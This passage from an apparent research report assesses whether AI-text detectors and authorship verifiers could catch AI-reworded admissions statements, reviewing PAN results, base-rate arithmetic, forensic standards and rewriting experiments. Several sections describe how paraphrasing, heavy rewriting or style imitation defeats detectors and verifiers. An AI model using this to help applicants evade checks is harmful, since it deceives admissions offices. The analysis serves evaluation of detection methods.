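The best-known reply to Sadasivan and colleagues relies on the fact that a statement contains more than one passage. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a detector has *n* independent samples from the same source, the TV between sets of *n* human and *n* AI samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows, so enough sentences will reveal a difference however small it is in each one. In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two independent texts instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97.

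They also derive a number of sentences that is enough to reach a given AUC:

> n = (1 ÷ TV²) × ln(2 ÷ (1 − AUC))

For a TV of 0.16 and an AUC of 0.9, this comes to 117 sentences, while a 500-word statement has about 25. But the formula gives a number that is enough even in the least favourable cases, and far fewer sentences may be enough in others.

An invented example shows what an examiner can learn from 25 sentences. Suppose the examiner counts the sentences that have a single mark of style, such as opening the way the chatbot did with "Working with my chemistry teacher", and flags a statement with too many. The mark separates the applicant's sentences from reworded ones very well in the first row below (a TV of 0.8) and poorly in the second (0.2). Each sentence in a partly reworded statement has a one-in-five chance of having been reworded by AI.

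| Mark appears in own sentences | Mark appears in AI-reworded sentences | Marked sentences needed for a flag | Unaided statements flagged | Partly reworded statements flagged | Fully reworded statements flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 90% | 6 of 25 | 3% | 66% | nearly 100% |
| 40% | 60% | 15 of 25 | 3% | 8% | 59% |

So more text can help a great deal. With the strong mark, testing 25 sentences catches two-thirds of partial rewrites, whereas testing a single passage could never catch more than about a fifth at a similar false positive rate. With the weak mark, testing 25 sentences still catches over half of full rewrites but hardly any partial ones. Real methods combine many marks, and nobody knows which row a real applicant would be closer to. Kashtan and Kipnis warn that the signal in a single sentence may be faint or absent.

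Both rows also assume that sentences are independent, as the main theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues does, but real sentences are not. An applicant who opens one sentence with "Working with" may do so again two sentences later because the rhythm is still in their head. Marks then cluster, so more unaided statements reach the threshold of six by chance. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent sentences, but the extended version requires more text as the dependence gets stronger.

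Sadasivan and colleagues make the same objection about independence, and add that asking a student for several essays for one assignment is impractical. Admissions offices sometimes have several essays from an applicant, but the applicant may have had help with only one of them, whereas the theorem assumes that every sample comes from the same source.

Schnell points out that the two results are compatible. One concerns distributions moving closer together, and the other how much evidence can be gathered from any remaining difference. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, similarly suspect that researchers disagree less about technical matters than about how people use and edit AI text.

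Bevendorff and colleagues measured the variety of three-character sequences in human texts and in texts written entirely by AI. The averages for the two groups separated clearly only after about 2,000 characters. Individual texts were harder to tell apart, though at 4,000 to 5,000 characters the measure could pick out Google's PaLM 2 and several open models, all of them now old. A 500-word personal statement is shorter than that, at roughly 3,000 characters, and a partial rewrite might affect 600 of them. This is one weak measure, and better methods need less text.

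### Why it could help to know the writer

In theory, authorship verification has an advantage over an AI-text detector because it starts from the applicant's own writing habits. Garland (2026) emphasises in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that a detector must work without knowing how the individual student writes, so it has to allow for all the ways students write.

Suppose half of all applicants use a certain construction in 10% of their sentences and the other half use it in 50%. AI rewording uses it in 30%. The average across all applicants is also 30%, so a detector that has only the average can't use the construction to identify AI rewording, and the TV for it is 0. But AI's rate differs from each applicant's own rate by 20 percentage points, which gives a TV of 0.2. Garland cites the general rule that the TV between AI text and the pooled writing of a group is never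 more than the average TV between AI text and each member's writing.

Knowing how each applicant writes also limits how much those who write like AI weaken detection. In Garland's example, the student whose prose is closest to AI output is at a TV of 0.05 from it, and the university allows no student a false positive rate above 1%. A detector that applies the same test to everyone can then catch at most 6% of AI submissions. If the university knew how each student wrote, it could exempt the student who writes most like AI and still test the others.

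Enough editing can also defeat a general detector. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) proves that editing can make machine text follow the same distribution as text from one human source, after which no test can tell the two apart. Any human source is enough to defeat a general detector, but defeating a verifier requires matching the applicant's own writing. This is harder, although the applicant could give the chatbot writing samples to imitate.

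The advantage holds on average, but schoolwork does not help the examiner judge an applicant whose unaided prose already resembles the chatbot's. Garland's limits also apply to a single type of task, whereas the examiner has to estimate the applicant's habits from schoolwork, which is a different kind of writing from a personal statement.

The same inequality limits how much this difference can raise the false positive rate. Suppose a method wrongly flags 5% of the applicant's school essays, and the TV between those essays and the applicant's unaided personal statements is 0.3. The false positive rate on the statements could then be as high as 35%. The actual rate may be lower, but testing the method on school essays alone would not rule out 35%.

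### What a flag is worth

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. A hypothetical example has 1,000 applicants and a method with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 5%, somewhat like the rates for the strong mark above.

| | If 20% broke the rule | If 5% broke the rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applicants who broke it | 200 | 50 |
| Of these, flagged | 140 | 35 |
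| Applicants who did not | 800 | 950 |
| Of these, flagged | 40 | 47.5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 78% | 42% |

The method is the same in both columns, so a flag multiplies the odds of rule-breaking by 14 (70 ÷ 5) in each, but those odds start at 1 to 4 in the first column and 1 to 19 in the second. Schnell gives a starker example of a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of all essays are AI-generated, 95% of its flags are right, but if only 1% of essays are AI-generated, 16% of its flags are right.

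If 5% of applicants broke the rule and an office wanted 95% of its flags to be right, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.2% while still catching at least as many rule-breakers. By the inequality above, this requires a TV of at least about 0.7 for the whole statement.

Bevendorff and colleagues recommend that a method give no verdict when it can't classify a text with confidence. This would reduce false positives, but an office would presumably take no action on an unclear result, so some rewrites would be missed too.

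The rates in the table must also measure rule-breaking, not just AI use. Caltech permits applicants to correct grammar with AI. If a method's developers counted grammar correction as AI editing in their tests, they would have recorded flagging an applicant who had only corrected grammar as a success.

Testing several essays raises the chance of a false flag. If a method wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and its errors are independent, an honest applicant who submits five essays has a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of having at least one flagged. At a 5% error rate per essay, the chance is 22.6%. The same arithmetic applies when an examiner tests each paragraph of one statement separately to find the reworded one.

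An office could require two flagged essays before acting, which would cut the 4.9% to about 0.1%, but it would then usually miss an applicant who had AI reword only one essay. The 0.1% also assumes that the errors are independent, and they probably aren't, because the same person wrote all five essays. If a method mistakes an applicant's naturally formal style for a chatbot's in one essay, it may well do so in the other four. In the extreme case, where it flags either all of an applicant's essays or none, 1% of honest applicants would have all five flagged, and requiring two flags would protect none of them.

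## How often authorship verification errs on human writing

The error rates in the worked examples so far were invented, but researchers have measured real ones on writing done without AI. A method that fails to match a person's writing to their other work will flag honest applicants. A method that cannot tell two people's writing apart is also unlikely to detect a chatbot's changes to a draft that still contains many of the applicant's own phrases.

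Much of the evidence comes from PAN, a series of workshops and competitions on digital text forensics. The organisers give every team the same training data, then run each team's software on test texts whose authors the team does not know.

In the 2013 competition, the known and questioned texts belonged to the same genre. PAN's *Authorship Verification 2013* (2013) reports that Shachar Seidman's variant of the Impostors method won with a score of 0.753. For a method that answers every case, that score is the share of correct answers, so the best system was wrong in about one case in four.

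The 2015 competition was harder. The English and Greek texts in each case differed in topic, and the Dutch and Spanish ones differed in genre, according to PAN's *Authorship Verification 2015* (2015). Texts ranged from a few hundred to a few thousand words. The best English entry had an AUC of 0.811, and the weakest was close to chance at 0.517. *Authorship Verification based on Compression-Models* (2017) later reached 0.802 on the same English texts with a method that ran in seven seconds, compared with almost 22 hours for the winning neural network.

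A difference in genre did not always lower the score. The random-forest system in *Authorship Verification* (2016) had AUCs of 0.759 on the Dutch texts and 0.610 on the Spanish texts, which both mixed genres, and 0.602 on the English texts and 0.613 on the Greek texts, which differed only in topic. One explanation the paper offers is that the number and size of the known texts varied.

### Long texts of the same kind

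Verification looked much better when PAN turned to fan fiction, stories that amateurs write about existing fictional worlds such as Harry Potter. *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2020* (Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2020) describes pairs of stories set in different fictional worlds. Each story was about 21,000 characters long, more than five times the maximum length of a UCAS statement. Teams could train on 276,000 pairs, and the best system reached an AUC of 0.969.

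The test authors in 2020 also appeared in the training data, which may have helped the systems. The next competition tested them only on authors and fictional worlds absent from the training data, and the best AUC still rose to 0.987, according to PAN's *Authorship Verification 2021* (2021). The winner scored 0.950 on a variant of accuracy that rewards systems for leaving hard cases unanswered.

These are the best results in the PAN series, but they depended on a close match between the training and test data. One team in 2020 scored 0.963 on stories it had held back from the training collection, but only 0.685 on the official test. Kestemont and colleagues also found that systems still relied too much on topic. An admissions office that tested a verifier on convenient samples from its own files could similarly overestimate its accuracy, and discover the true error rate only after it had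 started flagging applicants.

### When the known and questioned texts differ in kind

The 2022 competition, described in *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2022* (Stamatatos, Kestemont and colleagues, 2022), resembled the admissions problem more closely. It used essays, emails, text messages and business memos by 112 native English speakers aged 18 to 22, and each pair of texts contained two different kinds of writing. The organisers put half of the writers in the training data and half in the test data, and replaced names and addresses with neutral tags. After they joined short messages together, essays in the test data averaged about 10,100 characters, emails 2,300, memos 1,000 and text messages 600.

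In 2022, the best AUC on a test that included essays and emails was 0.598. *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2023* (Stamatatos, Kredens et al., 2023) reports a best AUC of 0.616 on a test that kept the essays and emails but added interviews and transcribed speech.

| Competition | Texts in each pair | Average length in characters | Best AUC | AUC of a simple baseline |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
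| 2020 | Fan fiction, authors seen in training | 21,000 | 0.969 | 0.780 |
| 2021 | Fan fiction, new authors | 21,000 | 0.987 | 0.796 |
| 2022 | Two kinds of written text | 600 to 10,100 | 0.598 | 0.546 |
| 2023 | Two kinds of text, written or spoken | 2,300 to 10,800 | 0.616 | 0.516 |

The fall after 2021 has several possible causes, since the later texts were shorter and the teams had only about 12,000 training pairs in 2022. The baseline in the last column helps to separate these causes. It counts short character sequences in each text and compares the counts, so it needs little training, yet it also fell almost to chance. Shorter texts and the removal of names probably account for some of that. But essays and emails together contain over 12,000 characters, and no 2022 entry had an AUC above 0.59 on those pairs.

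A personal statement is probably more like a school essay than an email is, so these figures may be too pessimistic for a comparison with coursework. The fan fiction figures are too optimistic. None of these competitions compared coursework with personal statements, and the range from 0.6 to 0.99 is too wide for an office to guess where its own case would fall.

An AUC also hides which kind of mistake a system makes. The organisers published enough figures to work out both error rates approximately. Here are the rates for three of the 2022 entries, together with the 2021 winner, which the organisers ran unchanged on the 2022 texts:

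| System | AUC on the 2022 texts | Same-author pairs wrongly rejected | Different-author pairs wrongly accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Entry with the highest AUC | 0.598 | 42% | 44% |
| Entry that usually answered "same author" | 0.512 | 15% | 85% |
| Entry that usually answered "different authors" | 0.519 | 88% | 8% |
| Winner of the 2021 competition | 0.513 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

For admissions, the third column is the false positive rate. The clearest warning is the 2021 winner, which labeled only 10 of 10,478 pairs "same author", although half of them were. Its threshold had worked very well on fan fiction, but on essays and emails it would have rejected almost every honest writer. Its AUC of 0.513 means that no other threshold would have made it useful.

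The 2023 competition probably overstated how well some systems perform, because its essay and email pairs had already been used as training data in 2022. The organisers reran the best 2022 entry as a baseline, and its overall score on these pairs was 0.918, compared with 0.573 on the unseen essay and email pairs in the 2022 test. The 2023 winner had also trained on the 2022 data, so its AUC of 0.616 is probably too high. The best AUC from a team that had not used those data was 0.595.

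### Newer neural and LLM-based methods

The newest large test seems to show that verification has improved greatly. For *AuthBench*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) collected 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages, including social media posts, literature, news and blogs. They tested 47 neural models without training them further. They used each model to turn every document into an embedding, then measured how close pairs of embeddings were.

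The best verifier was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open language model from Meta, with an AUC of 0.968 and an equal error rate of 7.6%. The equal error rate is measured at the threshold where a method wrongly rejects same-author pairs as often as it wrongly accepts different-author pairs. The best method based on counting character and word sequences had an equal error rate of 21.3%. If the 7.6% rate held for UCAS applicants, and all 700,000 had written their own statements, the verifier would wrongly flag about 53,000 of them.

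Even that figure may be too favourable, because Huang and colleagues compared every test document with every candidate document in the pool. If the test texts have the same mix of languages as the whole collection, about 87% of random pairs are in two different languages. A model can separate a Korean post from a Russian one by language alone, without using style. An admissions office would be comparing English texts with each other, often by applicants writing about the same subject, such as chemistry.

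Models did worse on the second task in *AuthBench*, which required finding other texts by the same author among 21,808 candidates. The best model placed a correct text in its top five only 26% of the time. The two results are compatible because a method that wrongly accepts 7.6% of candidates would accept about 1,650 wrong ones in each search.

However, only 1.7% of the documents in *AuthBench* have more than 500 tokens, so most are shorter than a full personal statement. Verification might be more accurate on longer texts.

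Miralles-González and colleagues tested their paraphrase-based method on eleven collections and reported F1 scores, which fall with both false positives and false negatives. Their best version, built on a language model with 24 billion parameters, averaged 75%. It scored 84% to 85% on the two fan fiction collections. The 2021 PAN winner, which had trained on labelled fan fiction, scored 95%.

Nine of the eleven collections came from a task closer to detecting partial rewriting, in which software must determine whether neighbouring paragraphs have the same author. In the 2024 set of Reddit posts, the method scored 84% on the easiest version and 69% on the hardest, where the paragraphs shared a topic. A personal statement is like the hardest version because a reworded paragraph about soil, for example, sits between other paragraphs about soil. It is also harder in one respect, because the applicant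 wrote the original version of the chatbot's paragraph.

Asking a language model directly whether two texts have the same author worked worse. Miralles-González and colleagues tried two prompting methods, and the better one averaged 57% with a 24-billion-parameter model. That model is small by current standards, and the researchers did not test commercial models, so the best models of 2026 may do better. But nobody has measured how often a chatbot errs when an admissions officer pastes in two personal statements and asks whether the same person wrote them.

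### Forensic tests and what courts ask

Courts consider a method's errors when they assess expert evidence. Under the US Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a federal judge considers a method's known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether it has been tested, has passed peer review and is accepted in the relevant field. Under the Criminal Practice Directions in England, judges should consider factors including the validity of an expert's methods and the margin of uncertainty in the results.

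In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal court in New Jersey allowed an FBI agent to describe similarities between the defendant's known writing and disputed letters, but not to give an opinion on who wrote the letters. An admissions office could similarly treat differences between a statement and an applicant's schoolwork as a reason to ask questions, but not as proof that the applicant didn't write the statement.

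Zeng and Nini regard the likelihood ratio as the basis for admitting and interpreting forensic evidence, and some researchers publish how good their ratios are. They usually measure this with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, where 0 is perfect. In 2017 the linguist Shunichi Ishihara tested a combination of three methods on chat messages by 115 people. With 1,500 tokens in each group of messages, the combination scored 0.15, which is very good. However, Ishihara found that some ratios were unrealistically strong, and tried capping them. The kind of text also matters, since LambdaG did far worse on scientific papers than on chat logs.

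A personal statement is more like the scientific papers than the chat messages in one way, since its writer has worked to make it sound formal and correct. Chat messages show habits of spelling, punctuation and abbreviation that people remove from careful prose.

A method can perform well on one type of case and poorly on another. Zeng and Nini tested six methods on AI imitations of particular people and on genuine texts by different authors. On emails by employees of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for the imitations than for genuine emails by other people. Since a rejection rate cannot exceed 100%, LUAR rejected at most 59% of the genuine emails by other people and wrongly accepted at least 41%. The same calculation gives a wrongful acceptance rate of at least 29% for n-gram tracing. Errors of this kind would let through a personal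 statement written by an applicant's cousin.

Kestemont and colleagues had intended the third competition in their series to put teams in the position of judges in court, where the highest reliability is necessary. A forensic expert can report that the evidence is inconclusive. Yet in 2022, five of the seven entries gave a definite answer for all 10,478 pairs, although they performed close to chance.

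### Trials on student work

In *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools* (2019), Magnus Stavngaard and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen trained neural networks to compare a student's new essay with earlier ones. The training essays came from the Danish company MaCom, whose archive held work from about 90% of the country's high schools. On a test set where half the essays were the student's own and half were by another person, the networks reached an accuracy of 87.5% and an AUC of 0.947.

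This is the most encouraging result for admissions, because the writers were teenagers and the system used their real schoolwork. But the system compared school essays only with other school essays, and its networks were trained on far more student writing than an admissions office is likely to have.

A system with 87.5% accuracy would still lead to many false accusations. If its error rate were the same for ghostwritten and genuine essays, and 10 essays in 1,000 were ghostwritten, it would catch about 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 124 of the other 990. The school could require stronger evidence before flagging an essay, but it would then miss more of the ghostwritten ones.

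In a 2014 study using the Danish archive, Niels Dalum Hansen and colleagues tried to identify which secondary school student had written an essay. They were right 84% of the time when they used all of each student's earlier work, and 71.9% of the time when they used only the five most recent pieces. Including older essays therefore helped more than it hurt, at least over a few years of school. An admissions office with three essays would be closer to the five-piece condition.

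Stephan Lorenzen and colleagues later analysed more than 100,000 essays by over 10,000 Danish high school students. They found that students' styles became less alike as they moved through school. This should make older students easier to tell apart, but it also means a student's early essays are a poorer guide to how that student writes at 18. Some students changed gradually, while others had periods of little development or even setbacks, so no single correction for age would suit everyone.

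In a 2018 pilot, Phillip Dawson and Wendy Sutherland-Smith of Deakin University in Australia tested human judgement by giving seven experienced markers the same 20 psychology assignments, six of which the researchers had bought from essay-writing websites. The markers knew they were looking for bought work. They detected it 62% of the time and mistook genuine student work for bought work 4% of the time. The 4% figure is rough because the study included only 14 genuine assignments.

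Dawson, Sutherland-Smith and Mark Ricksen then tested an early version of Authorship Investigate, a tool from the plagiarism-detection company Turnitin that compares an assignment with a student's previous work. Markers detected 59% of bought assignments when they had the tool's report, up from 48%.

A bought assignment should be easier to detect than a partly reworded one, because the student wrote none of it. The markers could also look for signs other than style, such as an essay that did not quite answer the question. They would find no such sign in a chatbot's version of the allotment paragraph, because the flood and the pH test are real.

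### Two failures and two successes

The cusum technique was meant to find the places in a short text where someone else's words began, which is almost exactly what an admissions office would want. Andrew Morton, a Scottish clergyman and scholar, promoted it as a forensic method. The analyst chose a supposed habit, such as using words of two or three letters, and counted how often it occurred in each sentence. The analyst then charted running totals for the habit and for sentence length, and laid one chart over the other. Supposedly, the text had one author if the lines stayed together, and someone else had added to it if they separated.

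Defence lawyers in the early 1990s used cusum to argue that police had altered confessions, and the Court of Appeal in London heard such evidence in 1991, before anyone had established the technique's error rate. Statisticians and psychologists who tested it over the next few years found it unreliable. The habits it depended on varied within one person's writing. Judging whether two lines had separated was also subjective, so an analyst who expected to find an insertion could easily see one.

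Donald Foster, an English professor at Vassar College, made a different mistake when he argued that Shakespeare wrote *A Funeral Elegy*, a 1612 poem signed "W. S.". Foster had become famous in 1996 for correctly naming the journalist Joe Klein as the anonymous author of the novel *Primary Colors*. Other scholars showed that the playwright John Ford was a much better match for the elegy, and Foster accepted this in 2002. Some of the resemblance to Shakespeare was real, but it was weak evidence of authorship because the comparison left out a closer candidate.

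In a 2003 magazine article, Foster also used textual evidence that pointed to the scientist Steven Hatfill as a suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks. Hatfill sued, and the parties settled. The US Justice Department cleared him in 2008. Foster's success with *Primary Colors* was a single case, so it had not shown how often his approach would be wrong.

The best-known success came in 2013, when *The Sunday Times* received a tip that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. The newspaper asked Patrick Juola, a computer scientist at Duquesne University, and Peter Millican, a philosopher at Oxford, to compare the book with novels by Rowling and other writers. Juola examined word lengths, common words, pairs of neighbouring words and sequences of four characters. Rowling was the most consistent match, and she then confirmed that she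 wrote the book.

The analysts had far better conditions than exist in admissions. They had whole novels, a short list of candidates and a tip that already pointed to one of them, and Rowling could settle the question by admitting she wrote the book. Her publishers had presumably edited all the books, but copy-editing leaves most of a novel's sentences unchanged, so a text of over a hundred thousand words still contains plenty of the author's own writing to measure. A teacher can revise every sentence of an applicant's 500-word statement in an evening.

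Stylometry has also succeeded in a murder case. Zeng and Nini recount how Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie during a trip around the world, then sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists saw that the semicolons in the later emails had a different grammatical function from those in Debbie's own. Here too, the analysts knew who the other writer was likely to be and could compare the disputed emails with both people's writing habits.

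*Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) lists what this kind of analysis requires. The questioned text should usually have at least several hundred words, and the known texts several thousand. Each text should have a single author, and all of them should be roughly alike in genre, formality and writing conditions. The questioned text should also not have been thoroughly edited.

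A personal statement is long enough, and an applicant might be able to supply enough schoolwork, although it would differ in genre. Applicants are least likely to meet the editing requirement, because UCAS tells them to seek feedback. The emails, chat messages and fan fiction in the tests above were mostly written without help from others. None of these tests measured how often a verifier would reject an honest statement that a teacher and two parents had worked on.

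## Experiments on how AI rewriting changes a writer's measurable style

In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) ran the experiment closest to the admissions question. They had an AI model reword writing from before the chatbot era, then tested whether software could identify the writer. The texts were blog posts by 50 people, emails by 20 Enron employees and news articles by 25 Reuters journalists. They averaged 190 words, closer to a paragraph or two of a personal statement than to a whole one.

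Malik and Awan gave the model three prompts. In the light prompt, they asked it only to correct grammar and spelling. In the heavy prompt, they asked for a clearer, more professional version, much like the request that produced the chatbot's version of the allotment paragraph. In the third, they asked it to improve the writing while preserving the author's voice.

Two attribution methods were then used to pick the author of each text from the list. One counted short sequences of characters and words. The other, LUAR, compared the text with the average embedding of each person's earlier writing. Both methods had an average of 119 earlier posts per blogger, far more writing than an admissions office would have for an applicant.

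| Texts | Method | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy after heavy rewriting | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blogs | Counting sequences | 81.0% | 42.5% | 2% |
| Blogs | LUAR | 81.5% | 15.0% | 2% |
| Emails | Counting sequences | 93.8% | 65.1% | 5% |
| Emails | LUAR | 71.3% | 18.8% | 5% |
| News | Counting sequences | 91.0% | 81.0% | 4% |
| News | LUAR | 71.0% | 70.0% | 4% |

LUAR's accuracy on blogs fell by 66.5 percentage points. It assigned 85% of the rewrites to the wrong blogger but still did better than guessing, so the rewrites kept some trace of their authors. The email result is less certain because the test used only 80 emails, and the true drop could plausibly be from 31 to 71 points.

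Correcting grammar reduced accuracy much less. The light prompt lowered the counting method's accuracy by 5 points on blogs and by about 4 on emails, though the drop on emails could be due to chance. A conventional grammar corrector, which fixes errors without generating new text and is a kind of help Caltech permits, still lowered LUAR's accuracy by 15 points. Asking the AI to preserve the author's voice reduced the loss for the counting method, but LUAR still lost most of its ability to identify the writer.

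Heavy rewriting hardly affected LUAR on the news articles because each journalist covered a fixed subject, which the rewriting didn't change. Attribution from function words alone did get worse, so the journalists' styles had changed. A shared subject could also hide a change in style if the allotment applicant's schoolwork included a project on soil.

Collecting more text from each person did not solve the problem. In a test with 20 bloggers, LUAR identified every writer once it had eight original posts from each, but with rewritten posts its accuracy levelled off at about 50%. Averaging over many posts removes random variation, but not a change that the AI makes to every post. A consistent change might help verification, although Malik and Awan did not test this, because several essays that all differ from an applicant's schoolwork in the same way are stronger evidence of a mismatch than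 a single essay.

They use the term "double erasure" for text that is hard to trace to its human author and hard to recognise as AI-assisted. Their experiment measured only the first effect. For the second, they cite earlier research in which paraphrasing defeated AI-text detectors, and they report no detector scores for their own rewrites. Newer tools may be better at recognising AI-assisted text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on documents in which a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written, reworded or polished the prose. Fable 5.2 recognised the prose as AI's in 81% of them. Where double erasure occurs, an admissions office would have a statement that does not match the applicant's schoolwork and no evidence to explain the mismatch.

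The experiment also lacked a comparison with human editors, which Malik and Awan suggest for future work, so it cannot show how much of the 66.5-point loss is specific to AI. LUAR might have lost just as much if a teacher had rewritten the same blog posts to sound professional.

### Results with newer models

The main rewriter in that experiment was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model. Two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash, caused similar losses for LUAR on blogs, of 58.5 and 60.5 points. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026.

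*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) found that more recent models also changed people's styles. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 first-person stories, which averaged 244 words and came from sources such as Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories. When the prompt asked only for an improved story, each of the 13 measures of style shifted in the same direction for all three models. On average, the share of function words fell by 8%, first-person pronouns by 9% and contractions by 31%. Commas rose by 67%, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

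Masking with POSNoise would not hide most of these changes, because it keeps function words and punctuation.

Van Nuenen then tried to match each rewrite to its original among the 300 stories, using measures such as word length and the variety of character sequences. Random guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time. The middle columns below give the average size of the style change in standard deviations, where 0.8 is large by convention.

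| Model | Change when asked to improve | Change when asked to preserve the voice | Improved stories matched to their originals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 0.97 | 1.0% |

Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the change in style by about a third. The models mostly avoided adding flourishes but still removed function words and first-person pronouns.

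Despite the low matching rates, a person could probably have paired many of the rewrites with their originals by reading them, because the rewrites kept most of the original meaning. The measures describe a text's general character and ignore which words it uses. The test also had only one story per writer, so it does not show whether a verifier would match a rewrite to the same person's other work.

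The differences between models matter more for admissions, because error rates that an office measured on text from GPT-5.4 might not hold for Gemini or for the models applicants use next year. The effect of rewriting also depends on the original style. Contractions fell sharply in the oral histories but barely changed in the most formal group of stories. A personal statement is already fairly formal, so a chatbot might change it less than it changes a blog post.

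### What lost attribution implies for verification

It would be wrong to conclude from Malik and Awan's results that a verifier would reject 85% of heavily rewritten blog posts. Their methods chose among 50 known bloggers, and attribution of that kind can give a different answer from verification. Here are some invented similarity scores for the allotment applicant, with a verifier that accepts anything above 0.70:

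| Statement | Similarity to applicant's schoolwork | Highest similarity to a classmate's schoolwork | Attribution | Verification |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Original draft | 0.80 | 0.74 | Correct | Match |
| One AI rewrite | 0.72 | 0.73 | Wrong | Match |
| Another AI rewrite | 0.60 | 0.55 | Correct | No match |

The verifier accepts one rewrite even though attribution fails on it, and rejects the other even though attribution succeeds. Heavy rewriting probably makes rejection more likely, because it moves a text away from its author's usual style. Malik and Awan's figures do not show how much more likely, or how many texts written without AI the same threshold would reject.

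*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* cites 2025 experiments by Alperin and colleagues, who used open models to deliberately disguise who wrote a text. Their attacks defeated verification in up to 92% of attempts, but were more strategic than asking a model to make a draft sound professional.

Partial rewriting is likely to be harder to detect. Malik and Awan's model reworded whole messages, whereas an applicant may have AI reword only one paragraph in five. Suppose a verifier averages its paragraph scores and uses a passing threshold of 0.70. If four paragraphs score 0.80 and the reworded one scores 0.55, the average is 0.75 and the statement passes. Light polishing of the whole statement could also pass, because it may lower the average only slightly.

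A heavily rewritten statement is more likely to fail authorship verification, but that failure would not show that AI was involved. In Malik and Awan's experiment, every wrong answer was another human because all the candidates were human. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, recommends treating AI involvement as a separate competing hypothesis.

Despite LUAR's loss, a rewrite may still contain information that could identify its author. Desai and colleagues gave leading models a single text, with no writing samples or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, and having AI rewrite human text only partly prevented identification. A model can presumably use a writer's arguments and interests as well as their phrasing.

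Asking a language model to name a text's author would rarely help with applicants, because the models depend on having the person's writing in their training data. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right author for under 2% of texts by people it reported no knowledge of, and few 17-year-olds have published much under their own names.

### When people edit an AI draft

Some applicants will edit a first draft written by a chatbot. This is drafting from notes, not AI rewriting, but it also produces a text that mixes two styles. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied this practice with 81 people, using writing tasks where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows, apologies and condolence letters.

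Each participant wrote two texts alone. For four others, they listed the details they wanted to include, and OpenAI's o4-mini turned each list into a draft (about 150 words for wedding vows). Participants then spent at least two minutes editing each draft to sound like themselves. Baumler and colleagues used LUAR to compare the edited drafts with each person's unassisted writing and with other AI drafts.

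Editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation towards the participant's own style, and more towards that style than towards other people's. But the edited drafts were still 1.4 standard deviations closer to AI text than to the participant's unassisted writing. They were also closer to other people's edited drafts than to the participant's unassisted writing.

Despite this gap, participants on average rated their edited drafts as just as representative of their personal style as the texts they had written alone. Their ratings correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores (0.24). An applicant could therefore sincerely say that an edited AI draft was in their own voice even if a verifier scored it as closer to a chatbot's.

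It's unclear whether LUAR's measurements or the participants' judgments were more accurate. LUAR may pick up features that people don't consider part of their style. It also estimated each person's style from just two texts, which could be as short as 150 characters and were for different tasks from the edited ones. Baumler and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated how well the edited drafts captured people's styles.

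Unconventional edits, including possible typing errors and unusual punctuation, made a draft more like the participant's other writing. Applicants who proofread carefully would remove many of these, whether or not they had used AI.

### Imitating a particular writer

An applicant could also give a chatbot some old essays and ask it to copy their style. Research on imitation is relevant here, but most of it is about whether a criminal could impersonate someone else.

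Zeng and Nini tested GPT-4o's ability to imitate individual writers in emails, chat messages and tweets. For each kind of text, they chose one passage by someone other than the target writers and had GPT-4o rewrite it in each target's style, using samples of that target's writing. Their four prompting methods ranged from a one-sentence request to a procedure in which the model produced several plans and drafts and voted on the best. Six verifiers then compared each imitation with the target's real writing.

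Most of the likelihood ratios indicated different authors, and the elaborate prompts worked no better than the simple one. Rejections were strongest for tweets and weakest for emails. AdHominem, a neural method, mostly gave inconclusive results. LambdaG and the Impostors method were slightly worse at rejecting imitations than at rejecting genuine texts by other people.

LUAR and STAR, both neural methods, rejected the imitations more often than they rejected genuine texts by other people. N-gram tracing did the same on emails. Zeng and Nini think this happened because GPT-4o's texts were more varied and less repetitive than human ones. The imitations had too few repeated phrases for n-gram tracing to match. The neural methods may have been partly detecting AI text, although they weren't designed to. Greater variety may be a weaker clue in text that AI has only edited. *AI Writers Have a Consistent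 Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) found that AI editing increased the variety of vocabulary only slightly, although van Nuenen measured a large increase.

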